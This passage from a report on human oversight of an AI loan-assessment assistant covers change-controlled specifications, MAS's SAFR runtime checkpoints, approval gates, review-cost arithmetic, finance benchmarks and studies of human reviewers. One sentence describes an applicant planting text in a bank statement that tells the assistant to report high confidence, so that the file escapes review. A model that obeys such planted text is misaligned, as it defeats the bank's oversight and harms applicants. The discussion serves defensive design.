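The last entry is broad, since almost any edit to a prompt can alter behaviour. Hsu and colleagues want to separate changes that void a Profile from those that require partial retesting and those that have no effect, but they don't settle which changes belong in each group. They also suggest the opposite default, where a Profile expires after a set number of days unless someone renews it. That would help when a supplier updates a model without telling the bank, and a cautious bank could use expiry alongside the change-based rules.

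For decision support, the claim has a gap because A⁺ and A⁻ cover what the agent may do, but not what other people and programs may do with its output. Neither set changed when the engineer connected the debt ratio to a refusal rule. The bank could argue that the domain O had changed, since O includes the use case. Listing the permitted and prohibited uses of the output is simpler, so the specification needs a field for them.

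### SAFR's checkpoints

A Profile declares limits, and other software has to enforce them while the agent runs. In July 2026, MAS and eight financial and payments companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and OCBC, published a design for such software, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), describes a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution.

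Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a "governance envelope" that comes with each proposed action, a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The software then works through four steps.

1. It matches the agent to its entry in a register.
2. It retrieves the rules that apply from a controls repository. These can come from regulation, the firm's policies, product rules or the customer's own instructions.
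3. A "disposition engine" compares the proposal with those rules. It executes the action, executes it with a flag for monitoring, pauses it for a person to approve, or denies it.
4. It writes the result to a log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace.

The log contains the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, as Fintech News Singapore reports.

A person gets involved before execution only when the engine pauses an action. The firm configures the rules, so it largely decides how often that happens. A bank that wrote few escalation rules would rarely involve anyone. SAFR gives the bank a place to put its triggers for senior review, but the bank has to choose them.

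SAFR is not supervisory guidance and does not anticipate any, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). MAS set out its supervisory expectations in guidelines it issued in October 2026. It had told Singapore's parliament in August that these would cover AI agents, PYMNTS reports. Adopting SAFR would not by itself show that a bank meets the guidelines.

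MAS and its partners wrote SAFR for agents that act on their own, such as by starting payments, approving credit applications or filing regulatory reports. But firms have also applied it to work much closer to decision support. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists wealth-management agents that review documents and write structured assessments, and others that draft client material within approved limits.

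Much of the design would also work for the loan assistant. A bank could attach an envelope to every draft, with its purpose and sources, and match the draft to a registered version of the assistant. The log would be useful too, but it would need to include the officer's corrections and reasons, because the officer makes the decision. The "execute and flag" outcome would work badly, because the officer may already have refused the loan by the time someone looks at the flag on a draft assessment.

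The bank also has to move the checkpoint to the loan system, where the officer presses "save". A firm can add SAFR to an existing agent through a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. But the loan assistant only sends requests to read data and save drafts, so a gateway around it would not intercept the officer's decision.

### Turning the rule into software

Many systems already use policy engines, which are programs that decide whether a request may go ahead. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, describe one for AI agents. It evaluates each request as

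Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, which consists of who is asking, the action, the resource it affects and the context. Π is the set of policies. The result is a decision d, such as allow or deny, and a set of obligations Γ, such as obtaining human approval or writing an audit entry. An engine that returns only yes or no cannot make a yes conditional on an officer's approval.

Raghav and colleagues work for SuperAgentX AI, so this is a supplier's proposal. Its central idea is older than AI agents. XACML, an access-control standard from 2005 that they cite, already supports obligations, so a bank may not need a new AI product to use them. The engine should be deterministic and separate from the assistant, as they propose, so that the model cannot influence whether its own draft needs approval.

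A rule for the loan system could look like this in plain language:

```
WHEN a person or program asks to save a lending decision

DENY              if the request comes from a program
                  or the decision uses a draft made under a
                  void or expired specification

REQUIRE APPROVAL  if no eligible officer has approved this
                  exact version of the draft
                  or a senior-review trigger applies and no
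                  senior officer has approved this version

ALLOW             in all other cases

WHILE WAITING     hold the file: do not save, offer or refuse
AFTER 2 DAYS      alert a backup approver and keep holding
```

The system reads the lines from the top and stops at the first one that applies. Suppose an officer approves version three of a draft at 10:00. At 11:00 the credit agency sends a corrected report and the assistant writes version four. When the officer presses "save" at 11:05, the system finds an approval for version three only, so it holds the file and shows the officer what changed.

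If the credit report fails to load, the debt ratio may be empty, and a trigger for ratios above 38% will not fire on an empty field. The bank should therefore make any missing figure a trigger. It should also hold files if the policy engine stops working, so that an outage does not let them through without human approval.

Software can enforce who approves, in what order and for which version. It can't tell whether the officer thought about the file.

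### Gates on items, batches and checkpoints

Hsu and colleagues list approval gates at the level of the action, the checkpoint or the batch, without recommending one. An item gate, which they place at the action level, holds each output until a person approves it. A batch gate holds a group of outputs until the approver releases them all, usually after reading some of them. A checkpoint gate holds the work at a chosen stage, so later steps can't use a result until a person has confirmed it.

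The table assumes 2,000 files a month, with 20 minutes for a full review and five to check the source figures. Each batch contains 100 files, and the approver reads ten of them.

| Gate | Officer time a month | Good at catching | Likely to miss | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 667 hours | Errors specific to one applicant | Faults that only show up across many files | Recommendations to approve or refuse |
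| Batch | 67 hours | Faults shared by many files | Errors in the files nobody reads | Letters asking applicants for a missing document |
| Checkpoint on source figures | 167 hours | Wrong inputs, before they spread | Bad reasoning from correct figures | Debts and income taken from the records |

A batch gate takes a tenth as much review as an item gate, but it is much better at catching errors that repeat across files than isolated ones. If the assistant misreads one bank's statements and this affects 30 files in a batch of 100, an approver who reads ten at random has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one affected file. If the batch instead contains two files with unrelated errors, the chance of seeing either is only 19%, so about four times in five the approver would release both errors.

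A batch gate is also legally weak, because an officer who approves 100 refusals after reading ten has not considered the other 90 applicants. The bank would struggle to show meaningful human involvement in those 90 refusals.

The insurer Manulife, which took part in SAFR, argues in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that oversight does not always require a person to review every output. It suggests testing, escalation and monitoring as alternatives. That approach is sensible for document requests, and probably for many internal summaries. It is riskier for refusals, because escalation only works on problems that the system can detect, and an assistant that has missed a debt will not escalate the file because of it.

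Under IMDA's framework for AI agents, firms should define significant checkpoints for human approval, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). For the loan assistant, the short check of the source figures becomes a checkpoint gate, and the full review of the recommendation becomes an item gate. Officers who have just confirmed the figures need less time for the rest of the review, so the two gates together should take little more than 667 hours.

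### The specification for the loan assistant

The invented bank's full specification follows. The amounts and time limits are examples, and another bank might reasonably choose different ones.

| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of lending signs this specification and answers for it. |
| Scope | Tier T2. Loans of up to £100,000 to UK sole traders. The assistant may read, compute, draft and recommend (A1 to A4). It may not take any action in classes A5 to A12. Its credentials allow it to write only to the draft store. |
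| Output class | The assessment and recommendation for one application, including the list of debts, the income figure and the debt ratio. |
| Permitted uses | A loan officer may use the output to decide that application. Credit-risk staff may use it to test the assistant. |
| Prohibited uses | No program may approve, refuse or price a loan using any part of the output. Nobody may use it for marketing, debt collection or another application. Any other use needs the owner's written approval first. |
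| Approver | A loan officer with authority for the amount and training in the source records. The officer must not earn commission on the loan, have introduced the applicant, or have configured the assistant. |
| Evidence shown | The officer first sees the debts and income next to the credit report and bank statements, and confirms or corrects them. The screen then shows the recommendation, the policy clauses behind it, any missing documents and the effect of saving the decision. |
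| Senior review | A senior credit officer must also approve if the loan exceeds £50,000, the ratio is between 38% and 42%, a required figure is missing, or software finds hidden text in a document. This applies whether the first officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. |
| Timeout | After two working days the file goes to a backup officer, and after five to the owner. The system holds it throughout and sends neither an offer nor a refusal. |
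| Version approved | One hash covers the draft, its sources, and the versions of the model, prompt and lending policy. If any of these changes before the officer saves the decision, the officer must approve again. |
| Record | Approver's name, times of opening and approval, sources opened, corrections, triggers, final decision, amount, reasons in the officer's own words, and the hash. The bank keeps this for six years. |
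| Expiry | Approval of a draft lapses after 14 days. This specification lapses after one month unless the owner renews it, after reading that month's corrections and rejected recommendations. |
| Changes that void it | A new model, prompt, tool, data source or owner; any new write permission; a new type of loan, applicant or use; removal of a check; a new agent or a new connection between agents. |
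| While void | The gate rejects decisions based on new drafts. Officers assess applications from the original records. |

The band from 38% to 42% is for files where a small error could change the result. It would not have caught the applicant with the missed second loan, whose reported ratio was well below the band. The comparison with the credit report is meant to catch errors of that kind. The officer makes it before seeing the recommendation, so there is no suggested answer to agree with.

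Hsu and colleagues set both of their sample Profiles to expire after one month, and the bank uses the same term. A head of lending who signs 12 nearly identical renewals a year may stop reading them, so each renewal requires reviewing what officers corrected. If officers corrected none of 2,000 files, the owner should find out why before signing.

The fallback is the most expensive option in the table because writing assessments by hand takes hours, and the bank no longer has the staff to do it for 2,000 applicants. The bank can reduce the problem by testing a new model on past files while the approved version keeps running, then switching once the owner has signed. This needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available for a while.

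### Three faulty clauses

Nobody could enforce the clause "A human reviews outputs as appropriate," because nobody could breach it. An officer who opened one file in 50 would comply, and so would one who read every file after the letters had gone out. The bank could replace the clause with: "A loan officer who meets the approver conditions must approve the recommendation on each application before the loan system saves a decision." A tester can check the new clause in a minute by trying to save a decision without approval.

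The clause "If the reviewer does not respond within 48 hours, the recommendation takes effect" usually comes from a reasonable wish to keep applicants from waiting. But if five officers share 2,000 files a month, each receives about 20 a working day. If one officer is ill for a week, about 100 recommendations could become lending decisions that nobody considered. A better clause is "If no officer responds within two working days, the system alerts a backup officer and holds the file until an eligible person decides." The bank must then make sure the backup officer has time to review the files, or applicants will still face delays.

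An approval clause leaves less to judgement if it names the exact versions it covers: "This approval covers only the versions in the signed hash. If the model, prompt, tools, data sources or credentials change, the gate rejects new drafts until the owner signs again." If the clause instead covers "the assistant and any later updates that are not material", the team that wants to release an update will usually also decide whether it is material, and is likely to think it isn't. Even a routine refresh can move an applicant across the cut-off, as it did in Han's credit experiment. Needing a new signature after fixing a spelling mistake in the prompt will irritate engineers. The owner could reasonably exempt such edits, provided that someone outside the engineer's team confirms that the assistant gives the same results on a fixed set of past files.

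## Choosing how many outputs to review

Under the specification for the loan assistant, an officer reviews every recommendation, which is the most expensive approach. If no rule requires a person to check every output, a firm can review only some of them. How many it should review depends on how often the outputs are wrong, what an error costs and how many errors reviewers catch.

### The cost rule

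Let p be the chance that an output contains a material error, and L the loss if someone uses it. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review costs c and catches a share d of material errors, so an expected loss of p × L × (1 − d) remains. Reviewing is worthwhile when

c + p × L × (1 − d) < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × d > c

The break-even error rate, at which a review just pays for itself, is c ÷ (L × d).

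C. K. Chow worked out a simpler version in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an item instead of classifying it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. The system should answer only if the probability that its best answer is correct is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where that probability must be above 80%. Chow's rule is the bank's rule with L and d both set to 1.

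Setting d to 1 is the main simplification. Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to each rejection, whatever happens to the item afterwards, but an officer who receives a file may still miss the error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that rejection makes sense only if it costs less than a mistake. Imperfect reviewers lower that limit to L × d, even when the output is certainly wrong. The cost can also vary between items, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). This suits lending, where a trader with five bank accounts takes longer to check than a trader with one.

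Learning-to-defer methods also let d vary. They train a system to pass a case to a person only when the person is likely to do better. Suppose a market trader takes most of her income in cash. The assistant may well get her income wrong, but an officer with the same incomplete records may do no better, so the bank should ask her for more evidence before sending the file to an officer. Training such a system requires many past files that show the assistant's answer, the officer's answer and the correct one, and most banks probably have too few.

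### A month of loan assessments

The figures in this example are invented, and the amounts are in dollars for comparison with published review costs. The assistant produces 2,000 assessments a month, and 4% of them contain a material error. Each error costs $6,000 if the bank acts on it, and officers catch 60% of errors. A review takes 30 minutes, up from the 20 assumed earlier, because the officer also checks the source figures and writes down reasons. At $90 an hour, each review costs $45.

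The break-even error rate is 45 ÷ (6,000 × 0.6), or 1.25%. At a 4% error rate, officers who review every file catch 48 of the 80 errors. This saves $288,000 and costs $90,000, so the net benefit over reviewing none is $198,000.

The bank can do better if it knows which files are more likely to contain errors. Suppose it sorts the files by facts it has before any review, such as missing documents or a debt ratio close to the 40% limit. This gives 500 high-risk files, of which 13% contain a material error, and 1,500 low-risk files, of which 1% do. Reviewing only the high-risk group catches 39 errors and saves $234,000. The reviews cost $22,500, so the net benefit is $211,500. Reviewing the low-risk group as well would catch nine more errors, saving $54,000, but would cost another $67,500.

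These results depend heavily on the catch rate. If officers catch only 15% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 5%. Reviewing everything then loses the bank $18,000 a month, while reviewing only the high-risk group still gains $36,000. A bank that finds too many errors getting through may therefore gain more by improving its reviews than by reviewing more files.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never make a correct output worse. If officers wrongly changed 1% of correct assessments, at a cost of $3,000 each time, the break-even rate would rise from 1.25% to about 2.1%. Sending more files to review would then expose more correct assessments to mistaken changes.

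### When the bank should review more

A legal duty to review an output overrides the calculation. If a person must consider each refusal, the bank can't skip the low-risk ones, even if reviewing them costs more than it saves. The bank can still use the calculation to find the cost of reviewing every low-risk file, which is $13,500 a month, or $9 a file. That seems a modest price for being able to show that an officer considered every applicant.

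A large potential loss can justify a review even when an error is very unlikely. Suppose a mistake on one of the largest loans has a 0.2% chance of happening and would cost $60,000. The error rate is far below the 1.25% break-even rate for an average loan, but the expected saving is 0.002 × 60,000 × 0.6, or $72, which is more than the $45 cost of the review. The bank should therefore calculate L separately for large loans instead of using the $6,000 average.

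Errors that share a cause are harder to plan for. In a normal month, the 15 errors in the low-risk group cost the bank $90,000 if nobody catches them. If a credit agency changes the layout of its reports and the assistant misreads 300 of them, the loss could reach $1.8 million. The bank can't predict this from last month's error rate, so it needs to keep reviewing some low-risk files.

L also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose wrongly refusing a loan to a trader costs the bank $500 in lost profit and the trader $8,000 in missed sales. If L includes only the bank's loss, a refusal is worth reviewing when the chance of error is above 15%. If L also includes the trader's loss, that threshold falls to about 0.9%. A bank that counts only its own losses will review too few refusals, because applicants bear most of the cost.

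### Sampling the low-risk files

The bank can monitor the low-risk group by checking a random sample. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if the bank checks 300 files and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, dividing three by the number of files gives the approximate upper limit.

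Finding no errors in 300 files puts the error rate below about 1% only if the reviewers would have caught every error. If they catch 60% of errors, 300 apparently clean files put the rate below only about 1.7%, and the bank would need about 500 to bring that limit down to 1%. A better check is to have someone rebuild the key figures in the sampled files from the original records, without seeing the assistant's draft. This takes longer per file but gives a more reliable estimate.

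The sample must also be random. If officers choose which files to check, they may pick short ones, where the assistant has less to get wrong.

If the true error rate is 1%, the bank should expect about three errors in 300 files, so a sample with no errors is unlikely. From three errors, the bank could conclude only that the rate is below about 2.6%, a limit well above the break-even rate. One month's sample therefore can't show whether the low-risk group is safe to leave unreviewed. A year of samples, with 36 errors in 3,600 files, would put the rate below about 1.3%. At that rate, leaving the group unreviewed would cost the bank only about $2,700 a month more than reviewing it.

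The monthly sample still helps detect sudden faults. If the assistant misread a fifth of the low-risk files, about 60 of the 300 would be wrong, and even careless reviewers would notice some of them.

### Officer hours

At 30 minutes each, 2,000 reviews take 1,000 hours a month, the working time of six or seven people. Reviewing the high-risk group takes 250 hours, and an ordinary review of 300 low-risk files takes another 150.

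Suppose the bank's officers have only 600 hours but must review every file. They then have 18 minutes per file, and the catch rate may fall. The last row of the table uses an assumed catch rate of 30%, half the original.

| Plan | Files reviewed | Officer hours | Errors caught | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, 30 minutes each | 2,000 | 1,000 | 48 | $198,000 |
| High-risk files only | 500 | 250 | 39 | $211,500 |
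| High-risk files and 300 sampled low-risk files | 800 | 400 | 41 | $208,800 |
| Every file, 18 minutes each | 2,000 | 600 | 24 | $90,000 |

The sample lowers the net benefit by $2,700 a month, a small price for early warning of a new fault. The rushed review of every file is the worst plan in the table, although it nominally covers as much as the best-staffed one. If the bank must review every file and can't hire more officers, it should at least give its current officers more time for the high-risk files, or limit how many applications it accepts.

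When review time is short, the bank should start with the files with the largest expected saving per hour of review. A file with an expected saving of $300 that takes an hour to review should come after one with an expected saving of $200 that takes 20 minutes.

### Error rates on finance benchmarks

The example assumed that the bank knew p. Chow's rule similarly assumes known probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that these are usually unknown in practice. A bank might hope to take them from published tests of financial AI.

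*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Each combination answered 230 financial questions based on real users' requests. The share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 0.9% to 47.0%. If these were rates of material error in loan files, the invented bank would review no files at 0.9% and every file at 47.0%.

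These rates are not rates of material error, however. Zhou and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only if outside evidence contradicts it and nothing the agent retrieved or calculated supports it. A false figure copied from a faulty source does not count, and neither does a debt the agent leaves out. Some hallucinated claims, meanwhile, would not change a decision.

The choice of harness also affects the quality of a model's answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's overall quality score varied by more than 17 points across four harnesses. On a harness called Pi, 41.7% of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with at most 3.1% for OpenAI models on OpenAI's Codex harness, though in that comparison both the model and the harness differed. A bank therefore needs to test the whole system it plans to use rather than rely on an error rate for the model alone.

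The DeepSeek and Pi combination also shows how good writing can hide errors. It ranked first when Zhou and colleagues scored answers against a list of what a good answer should contain, but fourth once they checked individual claims. Agents also sometimes made errors despite having the right data. One reported that a toy company's shares were up 16.6% for the year, although the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

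AI systems make more errors on harder tasks. In the same study, the average share of answers with a hallucination rose from 12.2% for simple retrieval to 19.6% for the most complex requests. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline on 220 investment-research questions written by experts. The system built by their company, Samaya AI, met 80% of the essential criteria on easy questions and 37% on hard ones. Across all criteria, it scored 56.0%, against 49.2% for Claude Fable 5, the best general-purpose model they tested. Samaya AI also built the test, so its system's lead deserves some caution.

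An answer can miss a criterion without containing an error, because it may only be less complete than an expert would like. The difference between easy and hard questions is more useful than the overall score for setting review levels. Zhang and colleagues also compared their difficulty ratings with the time experts took on 27 questions from another benchmark. The median time rose from 20 minutes for the easiest quarter to 60 for the hardest. If loan files follow the same pattern, the files most likely to contain errors also take longest to review, and a flat 30-minute allowance will be too short for them.

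An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *FrontierFinance* (2026), tests how well agents build financial models. It reports that they are good at extracting data but do not reliably produce work that a firm could audit and send to a client. This supports using a separate error rate for each kind of output, since the assistant's list of debts may be much more accurate than its judgement of whether a business can survive a bad winter.

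### Whether stated confidence predicts errors

Another way to estimate p is to have the assistant give a confidence level with each assessment. If the confidence is 96%, the bank would take p to be 4%. Whether this works depends on calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if outputs given 96% are right 96% of the time, and it discriminates if correct outputs generally get higher confidence than wrong ones.

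Models' confidence is often poorly calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy, and some responses did not give their confidence in a form software could read. One model in that study, Gemma-3-4B, was small and only 15.7% accurate, so the gap may well be narrower for stronger models.

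Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs in the work instead of asking whether it had succeeded. This fits the explanation in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. The paper also concludes that stated confidence can help rank outputs but is not a probability until someone recalibrates it.

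Recalibration uses past results to correct a model's stated confidence. If outputs given 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the bank treats 95% as 80% from then on. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16 to 27 percentage points, and recalibration reduced it to between 0.5 and 3.2 points.

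But this kind of recalibration does not improve the ranking. Suppose the assistant gives all 2,000 files a confidence score of 99%, and 4% of them are wrong. The bank can correct the score to 96%, which matches the average accuracy. Every file still has the same score, so the bank knows that 80 files contain errors but not which ones.

A trained credit score is more reliable because lenders can calibrate it against many past outcomes. Tiwari's prototype reduced the average calibration gap from 28.6 percentage points to 5.9 on loans from a later year than those used for training. But the score estimates whether a borrower will default, not whether an assessment contains a mistake, so a bank with an excellent default model could still know little about how often its assistant misses a debt.

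### Why a confidence threshold can fail

The simplest way to use confidence is to set a threshold and have officers review only the files that score below it. With a break-even error rate of 1.25%, the bank would review every file that scores below 98.75%.

The most relevant test is in *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Michigan State University and JPMorgan, asked five models questions about financial charts and documents. When the models rated their confidence in their own answers, they rated about nine in ten of their wrong answers above 80%, so a review threshold of 80% would have let all of those errors through unreviewed.

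The researchers also tried better methods, including some that read the model's internal activity. They then measured what share of answers a firm could use without review if it accepted errors in at most 5% of them. With one threshold for all five models, the share was below 1% on every test for the three methods they compared. But on the easiest test, a firm could have used almost half of the best single model's answers. The models were fairly small and answered between 35% and 61% of questions correctly on average. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better when accuracy was higher, so a firm could probably use more of a stronger model's answers without review.

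Even a useful confidence signal may save less work than a bank expects. *Pinocchio* (2026) tests an uncertainty-estimation method on three models, including GPT-5.2. To reach 95% accuracy on finance questions, a firm would still have to review 78% or 79% of the answers. For the invented bank, reviewing 78% of its files would take 780 hours a month instead of 1,000. The paper's cost example uses $20 for a junior review and $50 for a senior one, so the bank's $45 is near the upper end.

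A threshold can also stop working after the bank sets it. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (Singh and Rezaeimanesh, 2026) tested models that predicted share-price movements from news. Thresholds chosen using 2021 data gave no statistically reliable improvement in 2022 and 2023 in any of the 18 set-ups. This is weak evidence about lending, because the models' predictions were little better than chance, so there was almost no skill for a threshold to pick out.

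Their distinction between fixed thresholds and rankings is more useful to the bank. If officers review the 500 files with the lowest confidence scores, recalibration that keeps the files in the same order doesn't change which ones they see. But if they review every file scoring below 98.75%, a small shift in the scores could give them 1,900 files one month and 50 the next.

Averages can also hide differences between classes of answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the assistant were more overconfident about approvals than about refusals, for example, reviewers using a single threshold would check too few approvals.

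No confidence threshold can catch errors that the assistant has no way of noticing, such as the missed second loan. The assistant could be very confident in its 30% ratio because the ratio is correct for the debts it found. An applicant could also plant text in a bank statement instructing the assistant to report high confidence, which would keep the file away from the officer most likely to spot the tampering.

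The bank should therefore use stated confidence to add files to the review, but never to exempt them. It is better to classify a file as low-risk based on facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether the set of documents is complete and whether the list of debts matches the credit report.

The bank can then use its own reviews to estimate the rate at which officers find errors in each group. In the high-risk group, they find 39 errors in 500 files, or 7.8%. This is lower than the true error rate of 13% because officers miss some errors, so it already equals p × d. The bank can multiply it by the $6,000 loss to get an expected saving of $468 a file, without estimating p and d separately. Like a low override rate, a low rate of found errors does not by itself show that the assistant makes few mistakes.

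## How often human reviewers catch errors

The cost calculation assumed that officers catch 60% of material errors. That figure was invented, and few studies measure anything like it in finance. Most experiments on human review test whether people can improve a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay. Checking a document is a different task, because an officer can find a loan the AI missed by reading the credit report for a few minutes, but can't look up whether the applicant will default next year.

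### Planted errors in budgets and job descriptions

The closest test of the officer's checking work comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026). The researchers asked 1,261 finance and human-resources managers to review and sign off five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers received budgets, and human-resources managers received job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. The documents were identical in all three groups.

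Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference. Among the 23% of managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts, calling the author an AI employee reduced the share of errors they found by 7 percentage points, or about 16%. These figures imply that managers in this group found about 44% of the errors when they thought a tool had written the draft, and about 37% when they thought an AI employee had.

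Even at the higher figure, experienced managers, who knew they were reviewing documents, missed more than half the errors. If the invented bank's officers caught 44% of errors instead of 60%, the error rate at which a review pays for itself would rise from 1.25% to 1.7%.

The effect of the label is less certain. The affected group contains about 290 people, or fewer than 100 for each label. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention a comparison based on organisation charts, although the detailed analysis plan is not public. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) attributes an 18% reduction to a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the smaller group. Still, calling its assistant a tool has no downside for a bank. Managers in the affected group also held themselves less accountable for the AI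 employee's work and asked for a further review 22 percentage points more often, which helps only if the next reviewer checks the work more carefully than they did.

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied transactions at 79 small and midsize firms that use AI-based accounting software. In their small pilot experiment, described in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), accountants using AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those working without it.

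But MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that, in the firms' own records, accountants still tended to follow the software when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions. According to Stanford's business school, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its answer even when it was flagged as uncertain. A confidence flag's usefulness therefore depends on whether the reviewer knows how to respond to it. If the bank gives its flagged files to new officers because senior officers are busy, it may benefit little from the flag.

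### Overruling a recommendation

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). The study recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or job. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they received a loan of about €4 and decided how much to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had performed or repaid well.

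Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, but with the generic AI's grades they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. They did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more with it than without it.

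Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, and not automation bias. People in this experiment rejected much of the advice, yet their decisions still took on the AI's bias. A bank could therefore mistake its officers' rejection of nearly half of the assistant's recommendations for careful review. However, the game was very different from reviewing a credit file, and the professionals could not investigate applicants further.

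Earlier experiments with members of the public found similar problems. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would repay and whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss court. The workers could not judge how accurate the algorithm's predictions or their own were, and did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. Their 2021 follow-up with 2,140 people found that seeing a risk score also changed how people weighed risk. In a simulated government loan programme, seeing the score made participants more cautious, and they gave 8.3% less aid.

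In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved modern language models.

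Algorithms also predict better than people in real lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car loans, in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complex ones. Banks often send those loans to a person. They may be right to, because the experiment did not test people who could see the algorithm's advice.

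### Where loan officers add information

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a setting much closer to the invented bank's. Starting in 2021, a Chinese small-business lender let an AI model decide every application. When regulators capped interest rates, the model began rejecting too many applicants, so in 2023 the company hired loan officers to make the final decision. Each officer reads the model's report, meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, and sets the amount, interest rate and term.

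The researchers compared the profit on 18,490 approved loans with the estimated profit on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. But the typical change made almost no difference, and officers improved the result in 52% of cases. A small number of very bad decisions pulled the average down.

Officers did better when they used information the model lacked, such as a family member's promise to help with repayments or the explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were deciding at the end of a Friday, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse when applications were complex or they were tired. Together, complexity and fatigue explained more of the variation in performance than targets and personal ties did, and far more than the extra information.

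These results cover only approved loans, so they leave out cases where an officer correctly refused a loan the AI had recommended. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. For those, the main comparison used the terms the AI suggested in case the company lent anyway, so it does not show whether overruling the refusal was a good idea.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) supports the point about extra information with a randomised experiment on 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers used a platform that scores customers' credit and recommends credit lines. Half of them, chosen at random, received a slider to adjust the recommended credit line using their own knowledge. Their portfolios later had better payment records and credit scores than those of suppliers without the slider.

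All of the gain came from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk. Where suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider led them to take on worse risks, though they also won more sales. The experiment was short, and one of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board. Even so, its random assignment makes it better evidence of cause than Chen and colleagues' comparison.

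The invented bank's sole traders resemble the customers for whom the slider helped, because few publish accounts. But the bank's officers read the same documents as the assistant and never speak to the applicant. They can catch a loan the assistant missed, but they have little basis for making a better prediction. A 15-minute call for each of the 500 high-risk files would take 125 hours a month. On this evidence, the calls are likely to improve lending decisions more than a second reading of the same statements would.

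### Expert reviewers and better models

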